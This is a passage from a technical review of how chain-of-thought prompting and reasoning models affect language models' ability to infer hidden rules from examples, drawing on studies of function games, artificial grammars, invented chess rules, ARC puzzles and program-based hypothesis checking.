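The experiments used functions that map each number from 0 to 15 to a different output. In half of the games the function was otherwise arbitrary. In the other half it swapped numbers in pairs, so f(3) = 9 implied f(9) = 3. The prompt did not mention the swapping. The model received up to seven input-output pairs and then had to complete a line such as "f(9) =".

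GPT-4o's most probable next token was correct 21.4% of the time. When the examples gave strong evidence of swapping, the model put 98.7% of its probability on the right answer. When prompted to think step by step, it was correct only 9.0% of the time. With the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 7.5%. If the tests were spread evenly over zero to seven examples, guessing among the unused outputs would score about 8%, so step-by-step reasoning was about as accurate as guessing. GPT-4o's rationales correctly stated that the answer had to be an unused number, but they did not identify the swapping and ended in a guess.

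This looks like the duality that Zheng and colleagues describe, in which a model responds to a pattern it fails to put into words. But Dalal and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. They used one prompt template and small samples, with 100 games for most models and 50 for Claude. They also note that they compared two ways of reading an answer from the same model, so the gap does not show that reasoning caused the failure.

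Simple copying could also explain the high probabilities. To complete "f(9) =" after "f(3) = 9", a model only has to find the earlier 9 and copy the number paired with it. Dalal and colleagues suggest that a single attention head, a component that looks up earlier tokens, could do this in the small network they trained for the task. GPT-4o may have done the same without representing the general rule that the function swaps pairs.

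### Artificial grammars and rules with exceptions

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested chain-of-thought on six tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate. They predicted that it would lower accuracy on three of them, where the reason people fail should also apply to a model. Two of those three tasks bear on rule inference, and the third was recognising faces.

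The grammar task provides letter strings generated by hidden rules and requires the model to classify new strings by whether they follow the same rules. Liu and colleagues used 4,400 such problems from 100 grammars. In one comparison, GPT-4o got 94.0% right without reasoning and 62.5% with chain-of-thought, while random guessing would get about 50%. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o's direct answers.

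They also tried Tree of Thoughts, which raised GPT-4o's score only to 64.6%. They describe the method as running the model several times, so their version was probably closer to the full framework than the "three experts" prompt. The search may have helped so little because its evaluator had to judge ideas about a grammar that the model could not describe well.

Their explanation is that statistical patterns generalise better when the learner doesn't try to describe them, because putting a pattern into words pushes the learner towards a definite but wrong solution. This is plausible for a grammar, which can take many rules to write down, but it applies less well to the list puzzle, whose rule can be stated in five words.

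The task on rules with exceptions measured how quickly a model learns labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, three were irrelevant, and each vehicle had its own colour. The model labelled the vehicles one by one, with feedback after each one, and repeated the list until it got all ten right or had made 15 passes. The table gives the number of passes, averaged over 240 lists.

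| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o stopped improving at about eight out of ten vehicles classified correctly, the score it would get by relying on the feature that matched the label 80% of the time. Its context already contained the correct labels from earlier passes, but it kept trying to infer a general rule.

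The direct answers probably succeeded because, after the first pass, a model could look up each vehicle by its colour and copy the label without inferring anything. The task therefore shows that written reasoning makes models rely on a rule when remembering the individual cases would work better, but it does not show that reasoning makes them worse at finding rules.

Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, so their results do not measure how common such failures are. They compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct answering and chain-of-thought, and found that their approach turned up more and larger failures. Chain-of-thought had mixed effects on the three tasks where they did not predict harm. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences.

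The later paper *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) found a smaller effect on artificial grammars. GPT-4o was generally more accurate than the reasoning model o3-mini while the models were learning the grammars, but the evidence was only moderate (a Bayes factor of 4.6). On seven questions that tested their knowledge of the grammar afterwards, the difference was not statistically significant. The two models also differ in more than whether they reason, as do GPT-4o and o1-preview.

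Newer models still sometimes do worse when they think for longer. *BrainBench* (2026), a common-sense test of models including Claude Opus 4.6, reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. This shows only that the general problem persists in models released after 2024, because the questions do not involve inferring a rule from examples.

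### Predicting without having the rule

A model that answers correctly without stating the rule may have the rule in some unwritten form, or it may reach the answer another way. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to study this. Its rules add, copy, swap, replace or rescale the digits in a short list. For example, one rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. For each set of examples, the model must state the rule in one test and predict the output for a new input in another.

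Models were nearly always better at predicting than at stating the rule. Given five examples with lists of three digits, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 41% of the time and predicted correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%. When Li and colleagues added examples one at a time, most predictions became correct before the stated rule did.

A model might score higher on predicting an output than on stating the rule because an output is easier to guess. To check this, Li and colleagues changed one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three-quarters on both tests, and they concluded that guessing did not explain the gap. The drop shows that the predictions depended on the examples, but the tests still differ in difficulty. A stated rule must be right for every input and every position in the list, while a prediction has to be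 right for only one input.

They also compared direct answering with chain-of-thought on 200 questions for each form of the task. The table shows GPT-4o's results with no solved examples in the prompt.

| Form of the task | Correct rule: direct | Correct rule: chain-of-thought | Correct prediction: direct | Correct prediction: chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 46% | 50% | 76% | 57% |
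| Everyday situations | 43% | 47% | 72% | 55% |
| Code | 39% | 34% | 46% | 39% |
| Letter strings | 47% | 52% | 70% | 62% |

Chain-of-thought lowered prediction accuracy on all four forms. It did not make the stated rules clearly worse, and on three forms they were slightly better, though differences of four or five points could be chance. The gap between the two tests therefore shrank, on lists from 30 points to 7, as one would expect if written reasoning makes a model depend on the rule it writes down. This supports the part of Zheng and colleagues' account in which a rationale disrupts the unwritten process. It gives less support to the idea that this process still produces correct answers when the rationale is faulty, because there were few correct predictions that a correct rule could not account for.

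#### Similar examples in place of a rule

Li and colleagues propose that a model answering without written reasoning relies on examples that resemble the question. If it has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7], it can adjust that result slightly to answer for [3, 4, 7]. They tested this with five examples per question, using lists of five digits. GPT-4o predicted correctly 66% of the time with randomly chosen examples, 84% when every digit in every example was within one of the corresponding digit in the question, and 49% when every digit differed by more than one.

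When GPT-4o had seen similar examples and answered one question correctly, it also answered more than 90% of questions with nearby inputs correctly, but only around half of questions with inputs drawn from the whole range. A model that had inferred the rule and could do the arithmetic should be about equally accurate across that range.

But similarity cannot explain everything. GPT-4o still got 49% right when all the examples were distant, which would be hard to do by small adjustments. In the list puzzle, no demonstration looks much like the test input, and the correct output shares no number with two of the three demonstrated outputs. The model must have picked up something more general there, perhaps just a tendency to copy what follows a 0.

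*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models can match people at learning logical rules from labelled sets of objects, but it raises the possibility that they compute "complex, ineffable functions" that give mostly the right labels without using anything like "and" or "not". Such a function would be neither the rule nor a comparison with similar examples, and a model could not be expected to put it into words.

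#### Was there one rule to find?

Some of the gap may come from the questions themselves. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations did not check that only one rule fit the examples, so a model could be marked wrong for a rule that fit them all. It also objects to marking a rule as simply right or wrong, which hides how much of it the model recovered. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests rule induction with text games, also argues that the examples should be sufficient to determine the rule, and that the model should have to act on the rule over several dependent steps, where one lucky answer would count for less.

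*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) compared several models on tasks that combine images and text. Unlike some other recent work, it found that models that stated more accurate rules also gave more correct answers. The paper concludes that better rule induction directly improves prediction, but a stronger model would probably do better at both even if its answers never depended on the rules it stated. To show that the answers depend on the rules, researchers would have to change the rule a model has written and see whether its answer changes.

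## Reasoning models on games with hidden rules

Most of the models that lost accuracy with chain-of-thought reasoned only when prompted to. A reasoning model may have learned in training to drop a rule that fails, which should help if wrong rules are the main cause of the loss. But its rationales are also longer, which should lower accuracy if models do worse when more text separates the examples from the answer.

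Zheng and colleagues compared three reasoning models with direct answers from four large ordinary models on three datasets.

| Model | MiniARC | COGS | RAVEN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, direct | 23.5% | 20.4% | 23.7% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 24.8% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, direct | 26.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct | 27.5% | 30.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% |
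| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 18.7% | 13.0% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| o1-mini, reasoning | 30.2% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 28.9% | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |

The direct answers used about a fortieth of the output tokens, and none of the reasoning models matched Gemini 1.5 Pro's average. o1-mini had the best score on MiniARC, but it solved only four more of the 149 puzzles than DeepSeek-V3.

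DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the fairest comparison because they were built from the same base model. Their averages are almost equal, but R1 scored 6.5 points higher on RAVEN and 6.8 points lower on COGS. COGS requires a long formula in an unfamiliar notation, and a model may reproduce that better by imitating the ten demonstrations than by working out explicit rules. A chain-of-thought prompt had roughly halved V3's average, so R1's training seems to have removed that loss, but on average it added nothing to what V3 could do without reasoning.

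### Chess with invented moves

Jin et al. found a larger deficit when they asked models to state the rules of a game after reading a transcript of play. Their chess games have eight kinds of piece, four that follow ordinary rules, such as moving any number of squares diagonally, and four that follow invented ones. The transcript lists where each move starts and ends, and each piece appears at least three times. The 225 games cover every way of choosing four ordinary and four invented rules from six of each, so each rule appears in 150 games.

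The other games work similarly. Under one poker rule, a hand of alternating red and black cards counts as a straight. Under one dice rule, a roll with a prime total beats everything else, and under one blackjack rule, a hand with a pair of different suits loses. These games provide less data. Each dice and blackjack rule appears in only 18 games, so chance alone could move a single score by 20 points.

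The test compared four ordinary models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2) with four reasoning models (o3, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini). GPT-4o judged each stated rule three times, and the majority verdict counted. Most models identified more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On the special rules, the reasoning models did worse than their ordinary counterparts in all four games. The table gives the chess scores for the OpenAI and DeepSeek models, including two reasoning models from a follow-up test (o1 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1).

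| Special rule | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | R1, 32B | R1, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distance straight, then two squares vertically | 56.7% | 19.3% | 21.3% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| Any distance diagonally, then two squares on the other diagonal | 35.3% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 48.0% | 13.3% | 17.3% |
| Three squares in one direction, then one down | 28.0% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 14.0% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
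| Jump to the mirror position across the nearest piece | 68.0% | 30.0% | 34.7% | 46.0% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Swap with a piece up to three squares away | 18.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Any distance straight, then one square diagonally | 42.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 19.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Average of the six special rules | 41.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% | 30.6% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| Average of the six ordinary rules | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 92.6% | 95.6% | 97.1% |

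The deficit appears only on the special rules. On the ordinary ones, both versions of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3. A model can guess an ordinary rule from its knowledge of chess after seeing a move or two, but it has to work out a special rule from the moves.

Three moves may not be enough to determine such a rule. A piece that goes from b1 to i3 and from b2 to e4 could be moving any distance straight and then two squares vertically, or any distance sideways and always two squares up. The poker transcripts may have the same problem. In one, five consecutive primes beat three of a kind, and o3 concluded that the hand with more distinct ranks wins. That rule also explains the result, since the five primes are all different ranks, though other hands in the transcript might have ruled it out. Jin et al. don't report checking that only the intended rule fits each transcript.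 All the models faced the same ambiguity, so it can explain low scores in general better than it can explain why reasoning models scored lower than the others.

### Is reasoning to blame?

The main comparison pairs models of very different sizes. DeepSeek-V3 is about 20 times as large as the DeepSeek-R1 it played against, which was almost certainly a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the full DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini are also small models, and they were compared with large models from the same developers.

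The published paper adds two closer comparisons to those in its first version, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*. On special chess rules, the May 2025 DeepSeek-R1, presumably at full size, scored 14 points below DeepSeek-V3, and o1 scored 24 points below GPT-4o. Size therefore cannot explain the whole deficit, at least for DeepSeek. OpenAI has not published the size of o1 or GPT-4o.

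GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it judged its own rules as well as the other models'. Three people checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with every one, but all 100 concerned rules that o3 had written. The check shows that GPT-4o judged o3 fairly, but not whether it was lenient towards vague rules in its own style. Self-preference could not explain the gap between the DeepSeek models.

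o3's low score on a mathematics test suggests that a problem in the set-up could also have affected the game results. Jin et al. report that o3, without special guidance, solved 45% of 20 problems from the 2024 AIME, whereas DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, had scored 79.8% on that exam. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain so low a score. The cause may have been, for example, a tight limit on reasoning or answers that the marking program could not read.

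Telling GPT-4o to think step by step hardly changed its average on the special chess rules, which went from 41.3% to 41.6%. Li and colleagues similarly found that chain-of-thought did not clearly make stated rules worse. The deficit therefore seems to come from something specific to these reasoning models, perhaps the kind of reasoning they learned, rather than from writing before answering. Switching the thinking mode on and off in a single model would be a cleaner test.

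### Needless arithmetic

Jin et al. classified errors in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Grok-3-Mini. In a breakdown error, the model asked irrelevant questions. In a summary error, it reasoned correctly but misstated the rule at the end, for example by writing "vertical" when it had found a diagonal move. Errors between these two stages were needless arithmetic, generalising from too few cases, or inventing a rule with no support in the transcript. The table combines the errors of all three models.

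| Kind of error | Chess | Poker | Dice | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless arithmetic | 50% | 47% | 58% | 47% |
| Generalising too far | 24% | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Invented rule | 16% | 19% | 15% | 20% |
| Breakdown | 5% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Summary | 5% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| Number of errors | 3,659 | 445 | 151 | 191 |

Needless arithmetic was the most common error for every model in every game. In one chess example, the intended rule was to move any distance straight and then two squares vertically. The model computed the straight-line distance from b1 to i3 as about 7.28 and concluded that the piece could reach any square within about 8. But it had already noted that the same piece moved 2 squares one way and 11 the other, a distance of more than 11. Checking the rule against the transcript would have exposed the mistake.

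The label fits the dice and blackjack games less well. Their rules involve totals, primes, odd and even numbers, and averages, so a model has to do arithmetic to find them. In these games, the error must mean doing the wrong arithmetic or too much of it. The label is also hard to distinguish from breakdown errors. In the paper's example of a breakdown, the model looks for squares whose coordinates add up to a prime number, which is also needless arithmetic.

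Two people independently classified a sample of 100 outputs as breakdown, solving (the three middle groups) or summary errors, and agreed on 90. Jin et al. don't report how often the two agreed on the groups within solving errors, such as arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1's chess scores imply about 820 wrong rules, but the table of errors lists 1,109 errors for the model. Some wrong rules must have contributed more than one error, unless the counts include repeat runs.

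The classification identifies a plausible bad habit, since developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics, where looking for sums and distances usually helps. But Jin et al. did not classify the ordinary models' failures, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o would have made the same errors less often.

### Do errors grow with each step?

Jin et al. also offer a mathematical account of why more reasoning can make an answer worse. They represent the right answer as a point y* and the model's belief after k steps as another point, m_k. At each step the model asks itself a question and receives some evidence,

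g_k = α(y* − m_{k−1}) + ε.

The alignment α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the question is aimed. At 1 the evidence points straight at the answer, at 0 it is useless, and below 0 it points away. The term ε is random noise. The model then moves its belief by a fraction γ of the evidence, so m_k = m_{k−1} + γg_k. Subtracting y* from both sides gives the error e_k = m_k − y*:

e_k = (1 − γα)e_{k−1} − γε.

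Without noise, each step multiplies the error by 1 − γα. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the factor is 0.75, so the error shrinks to 0.32 of its original size after four steps. If α is −0.5 instead, the factor is 1.25 and the error grows to 2.44 times its original size. On this account, a model that keeps generating questions about distances on a chessboard would get further from the rule with every step.

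They go on to claim that the expected error always follows a U-shaped curve, falling up to some best number of steps and rising afterwards. The equation does not imply this. Suppose γ and α are constant, with α positive. Write ρ = 1 − γα, b₀ for the squared error at the start and σ² for the average squared size of the noise. The expected squared error after N steps is then

E(N) = L + (b₀ − L)ρ^{2N}, where L = γ²σ² / (1 − ρ²).

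Since ρ is between 0 and 1, the second term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches the limit L. The error falls throughout if it starts above L and rises throughout if it starts below.

With γ = α = 0.5, σ² = 1 and b₀ = 4, the paper's formula gives 4 as the best number of steps, at which the expected squared error is 0.91. But a fifth step lowers the error to 0.76, and further steps lower it towards 0.57. The proof in the appendix assumes that noise accumulates without limit, but each step shrinks the old noise as well as adding new noise, so the noise does have a limit, which a remark shortly after the proof gives correctly.

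The full formula has an extra term, Δ(N), for variation in how well the questions are aimed, and the U-shape would have to come from there. Random variation isn't enough. If α varies independently from step to step around an average ᾱ with variance τ², then

E(N + 1) = qE(N) + γ²σ², where q = (1 − γᾱ)² + γ²τ².

Each change in the error is then q times the previous change. Because q is positive, the changes all have the same sign, so the error still cannot fall and then rise. A U-shape requires something to get worse along the way, such as a model asking its best questions first or giving too much weight to its later ideas. That could well happen in practice, but it is an assumption about the model that does not follow from the equation.

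The experiments did not measure α, γ or σ. The idea that a belief moves gradually towards an answer suits estimating a quantity better than inferring a rule about chess moves, since "within a distance of 8" is not obviously closer to the right rule than "within a distance of 9".

#### A more general account of the cost

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful theory. It treats reasoning as a series of smaller questions, which may each depend on earlier answers. To multiply 7 by 26, a model can work out 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and finally 140 + 42 = 182. Each step is familiar even if 7 × 26 never appeared in its training data. But a wrong answer to an early step changes the questions that follow.

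They bound the expected loss by the sum of two parts:

loss with chain-of-thought ≤ loss on the last question, if all earlier answers were right + loss from reaching a different last question.

The first part measures the benefit. It is small when the steps lead to a question like those in the training data. The second part measures the cost, which depends on how sensitive the process is to small errors. Suppose a change in a question changes the model's answer by at most φ times as much, and a change in the earlier questions and answers changes the next question by at most δ times as much. If δ is at most 1 or φ at least 1, the bound on the cost over K steps is proportional to

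1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^{K−2}.

With 11 steps, this sum is about 2 when φδ = 0.5, exactly 10 when φδ = 1, and about 113 when φδ = 1.5. As the number of steps increases, the bound levels off in the first case, grows in proportion to the number of steps in the second, and grows exponentially in the third. When φ is below 1 and δ is above 1, the bound can grow exponentially even if their product is below 1, because forming the next question amplifies the model's earlier mistakes. Without a limit on sensitivity, the resulting loss can be as large as the loss function allows, even if each answer is almost perfect.

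Rule inference seems sensitive to small errors. In the list puzzle, changing one word of the rule, from "after the first 0" to "after the last 0", can change the whole output. But a model that tests its rule and replaces it when it fails can correct an early mistake, so long reasoning is not necessarily worse than short reasoning.

The theory assumes that someone has already supplied a way to divide the problem into parts, and that answering each part correctly leads to the right result. This holds for multiplication, but no known series of easy questions leads reliably from a few examples to an unknown rule. Zhang and colleagues note that an additional term for the loss is needed when this assumption fails. In rule inference, that term might well be the largest, because the hard part is finding the right questions.

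### Guidance that raised the scores

Jin et al. tried three ways to improve the models' reasoning without retraining. The first gave the model a template with steps for identifying the relevant pieces or cards, proposing rules, and verifying them. The second was a prompt that the paper describes as worked examples, and it contains a long first-person passage imitating someone thinking through a game. The third limited the output to 1,000 tokens, with an instruction to stop as soon as the answer was clear. The table averages accuracy over the six special chess rules.

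| Model | No guidance | Template | Imitated thinking | 1,000-token limit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17.1% | 22.3% | 45.1% | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 13.7% | 18.1% | 36.3% | 16.6% | 41.2% |
| Grok-3-Mini | 10.6% | 13.6% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 29.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 8.6% | 10.3% | 22.9% | 14.0% | 21.6% |

Together, the three methods added 20 to 40 points on several special rules, and o3 gained 49 points on the rule about moving three squares and then one down. With all three, o3's average was higher than GPT-4o's 41.3%. But most of the improvement came from the imitated thinking, which alone did slightly better than all three methods together for Grok-3-Mini and QwQ-32B.

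That prompt gives the model information about the task as well as guidance on how to reason. It includes the sentence "There's no need for math here", which warns against the most common error. It also tells the model to look for mirrored types, alternating colours, and pieces that swap position or move diagonally. The special rules include a jump to a mirror position, a swap, several diagonal moves and a poker hand of alternating colours. These hints leave the model fewer kinds of rule to consider, which would help however well it reasoned.

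The template isolates guidance best, at least in chess, and it had the smallest effect for three of the four models. It included an instruction to check their rules, but the models had to do this themselves within the same reply, as in a single-prompt version of ReAct. A gain of 2 to 5 points suggests that reasoning models benefit little from being told to propose and verify rules.

o3 gained 13 points with the token limit, so at least some of its long reasoning was useless or harmful. The 32B DeepSeek-R1 gained only 3 points. Since the prompt also told models to stop once the answer was clear, the gain might come partly from committing to an early idea. Jin et al. did not try any of these methods on the ordinary models, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would have gained as much from the same hints.

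With the combined method, o3's score on the 20 AIME problems also rose from 9 to 13 correct answers (45% to 65%). If o3 was given the prompt in the appendix, it was told that these mathematics problems required no maths. In that case, the improvement is more likely due to chance or the token limit than to better-directed reasoning.

### Current models on ARC

The newest model tested on these games dates from May 2025, and reasoning models have since become far better at the ARC grid puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists scores in *Results* for the original version, ARC-AGI-1, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. The table shows a selection from October and November 2026.

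| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 84.5% | 49.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% |

As of December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking on had the highest ARC-AGI-2 score of any commercial model verified by ARC Prize, at 37.6%. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, direct answers averaged 10% on the ARC puzzles. The puzzle sets are not identical, but a difference this large means that the low scores of early 2025 no longer describe what the best models can do. The leading models' scores now barely differ on ARC-AGI-1, while smaller models' scores still differ on ARC-AGI-2.

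These scores do not show how much of the improvement comes from written reasoning, because the models are also newer and their developers have had years to train on public puzzles of the same kind. Running one model at several levels of effort gives evidence about reasoning itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots such results and describes them as typically levelling off as thinking time increases. If the U-shaped error curve held for these puzzles, accuracy would eventually fall instead. Extra reasoning therefore seems to bring diminishing gains on ARC, at greater cost, without generally making the answers worse.

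ARC also differs from the hidden-rule games in ways that favour reasoning models. Each puzzle comes with complete before-and-after grids, so a model can check a candidate rule square by square. A chess transcript shows only a few moves per piece, and a rule that is too broad can fit all of them. ARC also scores only the output grid, not the stated rule, and Beger and colleagues found that one can be right when the other is wrong. Near-perfect ARC scores therefore show that current models can predict correctly after long reasoning, but are weaker evidence that the models can state the rule.

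Much smaller systems have improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open model, four graphics processors and no internet access. Its agents write candidate rules as programs and run them, so they don't have to rely on the model's judgement that a rule fits.

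## Proposing rules and checking them against the examples

An interpreter that runs candidate rules on the demonstrations provides the reliable evaluator that Tree of Thoughts needs, at least for complete rules. It can score a rule f by the share of the k demonstrations that the rule reproduces:

a(f) = (number of demonstrations for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) ÷ k.

### The list puzzle with a checker

The table shows five candidate rules applied to the list puzzle. The test input is [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], and the correct output is [53, 40, 93].

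| Candidate rule | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Output for the test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first three numbers | right | wrong: [83, 0, 22] | right | [21, 0, 53, 40, 93] |
| Everything after the last 0 | wrong: [89] | right | right | [53, 40, 93] |
| Everything after the first 0 | right | right | right | [53, 40, 93] |
| Everything after the first number below 10 | right | right | right | [53, 40, 93] |
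| Drop the first three numbers, or five if the list starts with 43 | right | right | right | [21, 0, 53, 40, 93] |

The failures can help a model find a better rule. Dropping three numbers from the second list leaves [83, 0, 22] instead of [22], which might lead the model to notice the 0. But the model could also just add an exception for that list, as in the last row. The patched rule then fits every demonstration but gets the test question wrong. The rule "everything after the last 0" gets the test question right, even though it fails a demonstration.

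Some systems take a vote among the candidates' outputs instead of choosing one rule, and weight each vote by a(f). Here [53, 40, 93] gets 2/3 + 1 + 1 = 8/3, and the wrong list gets 2/3 + 1 = 5/3. The vote produces the right answer without determining whether the marker is the first 0 or the first number below 10.

### From sentences to programs

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, had GPT-4 describe possible rules in English before writing any code. For each ARC puzzle, their system worked as follows:

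1. GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses and condensed them into 8.
2. It wrote 8 Python programs for each of the 8, making 64 in total.
3. An interpreter ran the programs on the demonstrations.
4. If no program passed, GPT-4 saw the error message or the wrong output and revised its code, for up to three rounds.
5. A program that fitted every demonstration, or failing that the one that fitted most, produced the answer.

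The table gives the percentage of 100 ARC puzzles solved.

| Method | Without revisions | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 17 | – |
| 64 programs, no written hypotheses | 23 | – |
| GPT-4's 8 condensed hypotheses | 24 | 30 |
| GPT-4's hypotheses, selected by a person | 26 | 33 |
| Hypotheses written by people | 38 | 45 |

With 64 programs and no revisions, the written hypotheses made almost no difference (24% against 23%). Revisions added six percentage points, but Wang and colleagues don't report revising the programs written without hypotheses, and those programs might have improved as much.

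Hypotheses helped more on simpler puzzles. On 1D-ARC, direct answering solved 39.6%, programs written without hypotheses solved 61.1%, and programs based on hypotheses solved 73.1%, even though the method without hypotheses had 80 programs per puzzle instead of 64. On List Functions, where both program methods had 64 programs, the three methods solved 31%, 59% and 69%. Hypotheses took extra calls to the model, so the total computation was not equal.

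GPT-4 proposed a correct hypothesis for only 49 of the 100 ARC puzzles and turned 33 of those into working programs. It was even worse at applying rules without code. Given hypotheses written by people, it scored 19% when it had to produce the output grid itself and 45% when it wrote programs instead. The interpreter therefore helped by carrying out rules accurately as well as by rejecting bad ones.

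In Wang and colleagues' experiments, programs that fitted every ARC demonstration also got the test grid right, with only one exception. This doesn't contradict the list puzzle, because a program is unlikely to reproduce several whole grids by accident. GPT-4 also tends to propose natural rules, so its proposals in effect act as a prior. The method is less reliable if the model starts inventing exceptions when its rules fail.

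### Refining rules, and failing to apply them

*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a related experiment in which GPT-4 proposed one or five rules per round, for one or three rounds. A program scored the rules on the demonstrations. Between rounds, GPT-4 saw the best rule's mistakes and tried again.

The rules for MiniSCAN were grammar rules that a parser could apply, and those for lists and grids were sentences that GPT-4 translated into Python. In a fourth task, ACRE, the model had to work out which objects switch on a machine. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which every test answer was correct.

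| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| Most common of five direct answers | 29.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 | 13.1 |
| One rule, one round | 45.0 | 46.0 | 42.4 | 3.8 |
| Best of five rules, one round | 48.0 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 9.2 |
| Five rules, three rounds | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |
| The same, with GPT-4 in place of the interpreter | 32.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 |

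This measure favours written rules, because one correct rule answers every test question in a task, while direct answering must get each question right separately. Scored by individual question, direct answering got 65.1% on List Functions and a single written rule got 51.6%. With five rules and three rounds, the written-rule score rose to 71.2%. On MiniARC, direct answering stayed ahead, at 33.1% against 18.7%. So writing down one unchecked rule could lower accuracy, as in the chain-of-thought comparisons, but selection and revision reversed the result on List Functions.

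Replacing the interpreter with GPT-4 lowered every score. GPT-4 then had to apply the final rule to the test questions as well as judge the proposed rules, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean it judged rules poorly. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the MiniSCAN rules it had found with the interpreter's help, the share of tasks it completed fell from more than 80% to almost zero, so its failure to apply rules could by itself explain the lower MiniSCAN score.

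The revisions were often small patches, and GPT-4 rarely abandoned a bad idea and started again. In one case, it first proposed removing every 2 from a list, then changed the rule to removing 6 if the list contained one and otherwise removing 2. Corrupting just one of eight examples also lowered accuracy substantially, and telling GPT-4 that some examples might be wrong only partly helped.

Proposing more rules did not always help. With three rounds on MiniSCAN, proposing one rule per round solved 95% of tasks, while proposing five solved 85%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that picking the rule that best fit the examples favoured rules that generalised poorly. But they also sampled more randomly when they asked for five rules, so the proposals themselves may have been worse.

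### Checking, or just more attempts?

All these systems give the model extra attempts, which could raise scores even without the checker. Qiu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that extra attempts explain the whole gain. On List Functions, voting over five direct answers did not help, while choosing the best of five rules raised the share of completed tasks from 42.4% to 52.4%. Picking one of the five rules at random would do no better on average than proposing a single rule, so the gain must come mostly from the check.

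*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) compares revision with independent sampling, using the same number of attempts for each. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model either wrote 6,000 independent programs or wrote 3,000 and made 3,000 revisions. The search prioritised revising programs that fitted more demonstrations, with a bonus for less explored ones. Both versions then used the weighted vote described above. The last column gives the scores after the models trained on their own search results.

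| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs, 3,000 revisions | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
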